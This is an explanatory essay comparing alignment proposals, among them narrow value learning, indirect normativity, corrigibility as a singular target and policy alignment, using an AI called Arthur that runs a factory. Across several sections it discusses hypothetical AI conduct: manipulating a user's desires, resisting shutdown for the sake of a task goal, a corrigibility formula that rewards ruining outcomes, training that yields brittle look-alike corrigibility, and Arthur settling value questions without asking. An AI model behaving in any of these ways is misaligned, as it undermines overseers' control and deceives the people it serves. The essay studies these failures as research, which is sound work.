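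Researchers could test a small part of this now. They might ask people to rate a contested plan after an hour with AI assistants, then pay them to study it for a month and rate it again. Some would spend the month with different assistants, and others with only books and each other. If the one-hour ratings predicted the later ratings in every group, a developer would have some reason to rely on an hour of assistance instead of a month of reflection. If the later ratings depended on who had helped, the experiment would show that Hugh's choice of assistants can determine what he ends up valuing, but not which assistants he should choose.

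## Can approval be kept to narrow matters?

Nobody knows whether an hour with AI assistants brings Hugh closer to the values he would hold after long reflection, so a developer may prefer not to depend on his answers to questions about those values. Arthur would then seek Hugh's approval only on matters Hugh can judge well, such as whether Hugh is still in charge of the factory. But Arthur would also have to use abilities that Hugh lacks. Otherwise Arthur would insulate the pipes and pass up the catalyst.

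### Goals that most people share

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano defends narrow learning by starting from goals that are useful whatever a person ultimately wants. Hugh wants to stay in control of his AI systems, to have money and other influence, and to understand the world and his own wishes better. Arthur can pursue these goals with all its ingenuity. It needs to reliably understand what "meaningful control" is, but it doesn't need a view on population ethics or any other question where Hugh's intuitions conflict. As circumstances change, it can keep collecting examples and asking him questions.

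Whether this Arthur could compete with less scrupulous AIs depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of people of comparable size could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for. If an AI that wants paperclips builds power stations, Hugh can have Arthur build power stations too, and decide afterward what the electricity is for.

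Christiano meant this as a premise for arguments about particular designs. Dai pointed out that trying to make it true is a good plan only if it isn't too hard and if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want. One problem is that people may care less about the distant future than their competitors do. Suppose people own 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI owns 1%. If people spend nine tenths of theirs on the present while the AI saves everything, the AI ends up with about 9% of what is left. Christiano expected this kind of loss to happen only once, since the shares stay the same if both sides' resources then grow equally fast. Dai answered that people could lose much of the future's value even if this happened only once, if on reflection they would wish they had saved more.

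Dai had also objected that an AI can't compete if it goes along with its user's mistakes, and these can cause a loss that keeps growing. If mistakes hold people's growth to 5% a year while the unaligned AI grows at 6%, the unaligned AI's share rises from 9% to about 21% after a century and 63% after three. Christiano replied that Arthur should serve Hugh's preferences on reflection. This avoids many mistakes but requires Arthur to predict what Hugh would prefer on reflection.

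Christiano was worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Arthur can warn Hugh against this. If Hugh goes ahead anyway, Arthur has to decide whether Hugh is making a mistake or getting what he wants, and the answer can depend on Hugh's ultimate values, which Arthur was not supposed to need.

### Approving how the agent thinks

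Even if Hugh approves only actions, Arthur can still infer anything it likes when choosing them. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano imagines an agent that needs the approval of aliens. It could watch how they behave, infer what they value, and help them get it. Christiano considers this an advantage, because the agent treats the inferred values as an approximation and departs from them when it expects an objection. But if Arthur works this way, it estimates Hugh's ultimate values even when Hugh is only approving this week's maintenance.

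Hugh could therefore require Arthur to get approval for its reasoning too, including any attempt to infer his values. A comment under Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) gives an example. A manager can state everyday work problems precisely, and the AI has a planning program that can solve them. The AI runs the program and reports the answers, but only because the manager trusts the program to solve the problem as stated without causing other trouble. This lets Arthur find a shift schedule that Hugh could never have found, though Demski admits that people may easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

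Approving methods works well when Hugh can test them on small problems, but it is harder when the reasoning is new. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator a certain way, based on an inscrutable argument about physics. People can only accept an opaque plan like this on trust or reject it. Breaking the argument into steps doesn't remove this choice. If Hugh has a 98% chance of following each step, independently of the others, he has only a 36% chance of following all of a 50-step argument.

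Arthur doesn't need a theory of Hugh's values under this design, but Hugh has to notice which steps depend on them. For example, a step might discount future costs by 3% a year, so that a loss 200 years from now counts about 1/370 as much as the same loss today. Hugh might approve the step because his accountant does the same thing, without realizing that he is deciding how much his distant descendants matter.

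### Leaving the question to later people

In the chain of future selves that Christiano and colleagues sketched in 2021, Hugh has to judge only the near future. They assume that somebody has already solved the problem of getting honest answers from an AI. In a simplified world without chance, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Arthur predicts who Hugh might be tomorrow under each action it could take today.
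2. Hugh asks questions about these people and picks the one he would most trust to decide for him.
3. Arthur predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. Arthur chooses today's action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it.

The choices can be mundane. If tomorrow's Hugh misses a meal when Arthur leaves the door unlocked and gets fed when Arthur locks it, today's Hugh will probably pick the Hugh who ate to decide. He can also pick another person, or even a machine, if he thinks they would decide more wisely.

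Hugh doesn't have to judge the distant future, but the last person in the chain does, which is why Christiano and colleagues call the proposal indirect normativity. Rough predictions of that person's opinions are enough for Arthur, because it only has to keep people safe, gain flexible influence for them, and use that influence once they have worked out what they want. This assumes that people are fairly easy to protect while Arthur competes for influence, and that they are content for AIs to do only the basics in the meantime. An unaligned AI also has to plan for later copies of itself that pass resources on to still later ones, so Arthur's extra work is mostly to learn what Hugh means by "safe" and how he wants to change.

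Small errors could add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because each day's choices affect who they are the next day. But ordinary life doesn't include a powerful planner that does better when the people at the end of the chain are pleased. Arthur might have less trouble making later people easy to please than earning money for them in a competitive economy. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people from one possible future judge a different possible future, so that making people easy to please doesn't improve the rating of their own world. The judges may then have different values from everyone in the world being judged, a problem Christiano and colleagues leave for later work.

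This design keeps ultimate values out of Arthur's decisions as long as those decisions can wait. When a decision can't wait, a rough forecast that later people will want to be alive and in control may not be enough to settle it.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give Arthur no view about how the future should go. In *0. CAST* (2024), Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes that goal as empowering designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control the AI. Adding a second goal, such as keeping the factory running, would give the agent a reason to resist being shut down. An agent that wants only to be corrigible can still run the factory because its principal tells it to.

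Christiano hoped that corrigibility would follow from serving people's short-term preferences, since people prefer to stay in control. Harms disagrees and gives the example of a man who wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that serves his preferences might manipulate him into wanting to exercise. Harms argues that a corrigible AI should instead ignore the wish and follow his instructions, even if his distrust is unjustified.

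Arthur therefore doesn't need to predict what Hugh would want on reflection, but it does need to distinguish informing Hugh from manipulating him, which Harms considers the hard part of corrigibility. Telling Hugh that a new machine would put forty people out of work may change what he wants, and so may a lie about the machine. The lie is clearly manipulation, but a true account that dwells on the workers' families is harder to classify. The designer of an idealized overseer faces the same difficulty in deciding which arguments Hugh may hear.

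Harms tried to define corrigibility mathematically, and later added a warning that the attempt had "failed catastrophically." The formula compared two imaginary cases and scored both by a randomly chosen set of values. In the first case, a person's instructions followed those values rather than the person's real ones, and in the second they followed the real ones. The agent's score was the first result minus the second. Suppose results run from −10 to 10. Obeying in both cases scores about 10 − 0, or 10, because instructions unrelated to the chosen values neither help nor harm them on average. Obeying in the first case and ruining everything in the second scores 10 − (−10), or 20. Real people's instructions usually follow their real values, as in the second case, so the agent would ruin everything. The error shows how easily a plausible definition of empowering people can go wrong, though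 it doesn't refute the informal idea.

Training Arthur on examples avoids the formula, but *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that it is likely to produce brittle substitutes for corrigibility, which look good in training but point in subtly wrong directions. Harms still hopes that an almost corrigible agent would help people fix it. There is hardly any evidence either way. When Harms gave an interview in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea with a benchmark or a training run.

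In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi takes a less restrictive approach and gives the agent five goals in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and having little impact. The task comes last, so success at it cannot make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simplified off-switch game. Both approaches leave open whom the agent should obey. Harms warns that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and should answer only to wise representatives, but someone would still have to choose those representatives.

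### Using Hugh's beliefs as well as his values

An ambitious value learner combines a person's values with its own, better beliefs. Demski proposed *policy alignment*, in which the agent uses the person's beliefs too. Suppose, as Demski does to keep the problem simple, that Hugh is perfectly rational and that U is exactly what he values. With evidence e, a value learner chooses

the action a that maximizes E<sub>Arthur</sub>[ U(w) | do(a) ]

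and a policy-aligned agent chooses

the action a that maximizes E<sub>Hugh</sub>[ U(w) | Arthur does a when it has evidence e ]

Demski illustrates the difference with a box of money. A very good predictor puts $1,000 in the box if it expects the AI to take half the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take it all. The AI starts with a database of proofs, one of which shows what the predictor does.

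| Agent | How it reasons | What it takes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | The amount is already fixed, so all of it is better than half | All of $10 | $10 |
| Policy-aligned agent | The person doesn't know the amount, and expects more from an AI that takes half | Half of $1,000 | $500 |

A commenter objected that a proof of the prediction would also settle what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. Without the proof, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 too. Demski answered that an AI might know the prediction without recognizing that the prediction determines its choice. Either way, the example depends on a very unusual predictor. Demski's more ordinary example is a plan that the AI expects to go well and people expect to go badly, with no time to find out who is right. Unlike a policy-aligned agent, a value learner carries out the plan.

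Evidence e makes this agent less limited by Hugh's ignorance than it seems. Hugh may like the maintenance schedule because he doesn't know about the corrosion, but he would still expect bad results if Arthur adopted it *when Arthur had evidence of corrosion*, so a policy-aligned Arthur rejects it. Hugh needs a sensible view of what the evidence would mean, but he doesn't need to have the evidence himself. Similarly, Arthur can use the catalyst if Hugh trusts Arthur's chemical simulations more than his own guesses. The method fails when Hugh couldn't understand the evidence or when he trusts the wrong simulation.

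Arthur also doesn't have to separate Hugh's beliefs from his values. Someone who ignores a danger may think it very unlikely or may not care much about it, and even an observer who knew all of that person's choices couldn't always tell which. A policy-aligned agent acts the same in both cases. Dai was less sure that it should, because if there is an objectively correct way to assign probabilities, Dai would want a more intelligent AI to find it instead of copying a confused person's beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that Arthur could change Hugh's beliefs by explaining a plan to him, and so might manipulate the standard it has to meet.

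### An admired role model

Byrnes looks for a version of approval direction in human psychology. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a man called Alex admires someone who values honesty and would love to have that person's approval, but not by tricking the person into thinking he is honest. The trick might work, but Alex is ashamed as soon as he thinks of it because he imagines what his role model would think. Byrnes attributes the pleasure people take in living up to a role model's imagined standards to an innate reward in the brain, and suggests that a similar AI might have something like it.

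This kind of approval applies to character more than to the content of a plan. Byrnes notes that a physicist might take pride in acting in ways Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither judged an idea in string theory. Arthur could likewise design a catalyst that its role model couldn't understand, as long as it acted honestly and loyally. Arthur would need to know what the role model admires, but not what Hugh ultimately values.

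Dai asked how anyone would keep such approval accurate. If Arthur's idea of what its role model would approve of diverges from what is good, no feedback will correct it, because a cartoon character can't object to a bad plan as the real Hugh can. Dai also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of a fictional or historical figure. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for building safe AI. If a few people sometimes act on such a self-image, even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it, then a brain can work this way and researchers can try to learn how.

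That is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't answer the objection to using the mechanism in Arthur. A person who sticks to a self-image against everyone's disapproval may be admirably honest or dangerously deluded. Another commenter suggested that an AI might come to seek the approval of copies of itself. Their shared standards could then drift without any person approving the change.

### Two energy plans

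All of these designs would let Arthur insulate the pipes. To see where they differ, suppose Hugh's company has to choose how to power the factory and the nearby town. Geothermal wells are worth 10 to the people alive today, and wind turbines are worth 6. In 200 years the wells will make the groundwater undrinkable, a harm of 100 to the people living then. Hugh has never thought about people that far in the future. He has a month before somebody must sign a contract for one of the two plans.

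If a loss counts for less by a fraction r with each year of delay, the wells are better when

10 − 100/(1 + r)<sup>200</sup> > 6

which means that r has to be above about 1.6%. At 3% a year, the damage to the groundwater counts for only 0.27, and the wells win easily. At 1% it counts for almost 14, and the turbines win.

| Design | What Arthur does | What sets the value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instrumental goals | Asks Hugh, because keeping him informed is one of the goals | Hugh's answer this month |
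| Approved reasoning | Asks Hugh to approve a value of r, then acts | Hugh's approval, perhaps given without much thought |
| Later people | Extrapolates, because the contract can't wait for them | Arthur's prediction of what they would say |
| Corrigibility alone | Asks, and defers to the principal's decision | The principal's answer |
| Policy alignment | Acts, unless it expects that Hugh would want a say | Whatever Hugh's present beliefs and values imply |
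| Role model | Tells Hugh about the water if its role model is honest; if it must choose alone, extrapolates | Arthur's idea of what the role model would think |

Policy alignment has an unexpected difficulty here, because Demski's rule assumes that Hugh already has a value for every outcome, and he has never considered this one. Arthur could set r to the interest rate Hugh charges on loans, perhaps 3%, and drill the wells. Hugh might be horrified to learn that Arthur had used his loan rate to make that decision.

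Asking Hugh avoids this, but Arthur has to describe the choice to him. It can truthfully report that the wells will do 100 points of damage, or that the damage comes to 0.27 at the company's usual rate. Hugh could easily choose the turbines after the first description and the wells after the second. Giving him both, along with the threshold of 1.6%, seems the best Arthur can do. Hugh then has a month to form a view about the claims of people who don't exist yet, and Arthur will act on that view even if Hugh would change his mind after a year.

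Arthur might instead try to leave later people with as many options as possible. The turbines leave them clean water. The wells leave them 4 points of extra wealth. If somebody invested that wealth for them at more than about 1.6% a year, it would grow to more than 100 points in 200 years. Arthur can't tell which choice leaves them better off without judging whether money can make up for the water, one of the questions it was supposed to leave to them.

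Decisions like this one may be rare enough for Hugh to handle. If Arthur makes a million decisions a year and one in 10,000 raises a question about values that Hugh has never considered, Hugh will have about two a week to think about. But Arthur has to recognize these questions, which takes some understanding of what Hugh cares about and what his views don't cover. If Arthur misses one in ten, it will settle about ten a year without asking him.
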